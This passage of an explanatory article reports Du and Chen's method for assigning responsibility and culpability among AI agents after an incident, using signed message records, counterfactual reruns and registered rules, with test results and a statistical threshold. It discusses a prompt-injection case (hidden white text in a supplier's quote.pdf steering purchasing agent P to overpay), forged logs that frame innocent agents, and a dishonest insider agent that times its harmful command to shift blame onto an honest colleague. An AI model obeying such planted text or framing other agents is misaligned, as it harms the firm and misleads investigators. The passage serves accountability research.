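5. It searches for the smallest sets of remaining messages without which the accident would not have happened, then reruns the system without them to check.

An agent's responsibility is a number from 0 to 1. In the simulated incidents, it is 1 divided by the number of messages that would have to be removed to prevent the accident, using the smallest such set that includes one of the agent's messages. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the accident, removing only one would not have prevented it. The smallest set therefore contains both, and each sender's responsibility is ½.

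The method assesses blame separately. An agent is culpable only if it contributed to the accident and its own signed messages broke a rule the operator had registered.

To test corrupted records, Du and Chen applied the same forgeries and deletions to the signed record and to a copy without signatures or seals. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and true responsibilities, so 0 is perfect. Other tests covered dishonest insiders and messages sent outside the record:

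| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Forged messages, signed record | Verdict unchanged, error 0 |
| Forged messages, unsigned copy | Error up to 0.365; an innocent agent framed in all 450 trials |
| Deleted messages, signed record | Error at most 0.122 in 450 cases; every deletion flagged, with its author |
| Insiders with valid keys | An innocent agent's causal involvement rose to 1 in all 600 incidents, but the method never found it culpable |
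| 31% of coordination moved off the record | 0.157 of responsibility became invisible; no agent received too much in 1,200 trials |

The perfect score against forgery follows from the design, because the program discards unsigned messages before it analyses anything. Du and Chen describe the underlying proposition as a check of the mechanism. The result for the unsigned copy is more informative because it shows how easily someone who can edit an ordinary log can shift the blame, even when the program analyses the log correctly.

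The insider attack would work on any record. A dishonest agent decides to give the harmful command only when a certain colleague has sent a message, and cites that message. The colleague's honest message is a true cause of the accident, because the accident would not have happened without it. In Ana's purchase, a corrupted P could choose to overpay only when the translation agent had reported delivery times. The record would correctly show that the overpayment depended on the report, and a careless investigator would blame the translation agent.

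The finding of culpability therefore depends heavily on the registered rules. When Du and Chen changed only the rules and kept the causal facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. If Ana's firm had a rule that agents must ignore instructions in suppliers' files, P broke it. Otherwise, P was involved but not culpable. The firm has to write the rule before the incident, and the verdict should state which rule was applied.

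In another experiment, real language models acted as a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier on school mathematics problems, some with planted faults. The method's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the transcript and named a culprit. The best competing method, which divides credit among the agents using Shapley values from game theory, had an error of 0.223.

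That comparison favours the new method because, in most of the failures, the correct answer under Du and Chen's definition was that a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, and a judge that names one culprit can't give that answer. They report that 95% to 98% of failures were of this kind, but their counts for the three sets of problems (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 91% to 98%. When they removed the rules about each agent's duties, the method's error rose to 0.408, the same as that of an existing method that tests one step at a time. Much of the advantage therefore came from knowing the agents' duties, and the experiment doesn't show that signed records improve attribution when nobody has tampered with them.

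The method also needs to rerun the system. On 184 existing logs where rerunning was impossible, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models reading the same logs. But in simulated accidents where no agent was at fault, the language models blamed one every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "none". The full method blamed nobody in 300 such accidents. A finance department that gives its joined record to a language model and asks which agent was at fault should expect it to name one even if none was.

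For the white text in quote.pdf, Ana's firm could run a similar test. Du and Chen remove whole messages, but P can't pay a quote that never arrived, so the firm should remove only the sentence. It would give P the stored inputs many times with the sentence and many times without it, using a dummy payment tool, and count how often P pays without asking for a second quote. If P's model runs on another company's servers, its output can vary from run to run. For such models, Du and Chen report a cause only if the difference is large enough:

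```
observed difference >= d + 2 * sqrt(ln(4 / a) / (2 * n))
```

Here d is the smallest effect that counts, a is the accepted risk of reporting a cause that isn't one, and n is the number of runs of each version. With 100 runs of each and a risk of 5%, the second term is about 0.30. If the firm sets d at 0.10 and P skips the second quote in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence, the firm can report the sentence as a cause only if P skips the quote in at most 50 of 100 runs without it. With 1,000 runs of each, the second term falls to about 0.09.

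The firm can run this test only if it kept P's entire context from 14:03, including the full text of Ana's instruction and R's comparison, because digests can't be fed back to a model. It also needs the same version of the model. If the provider has changed or withdrawn that version by the time the dispute begins, the test shows how a different model responds to the sentence.
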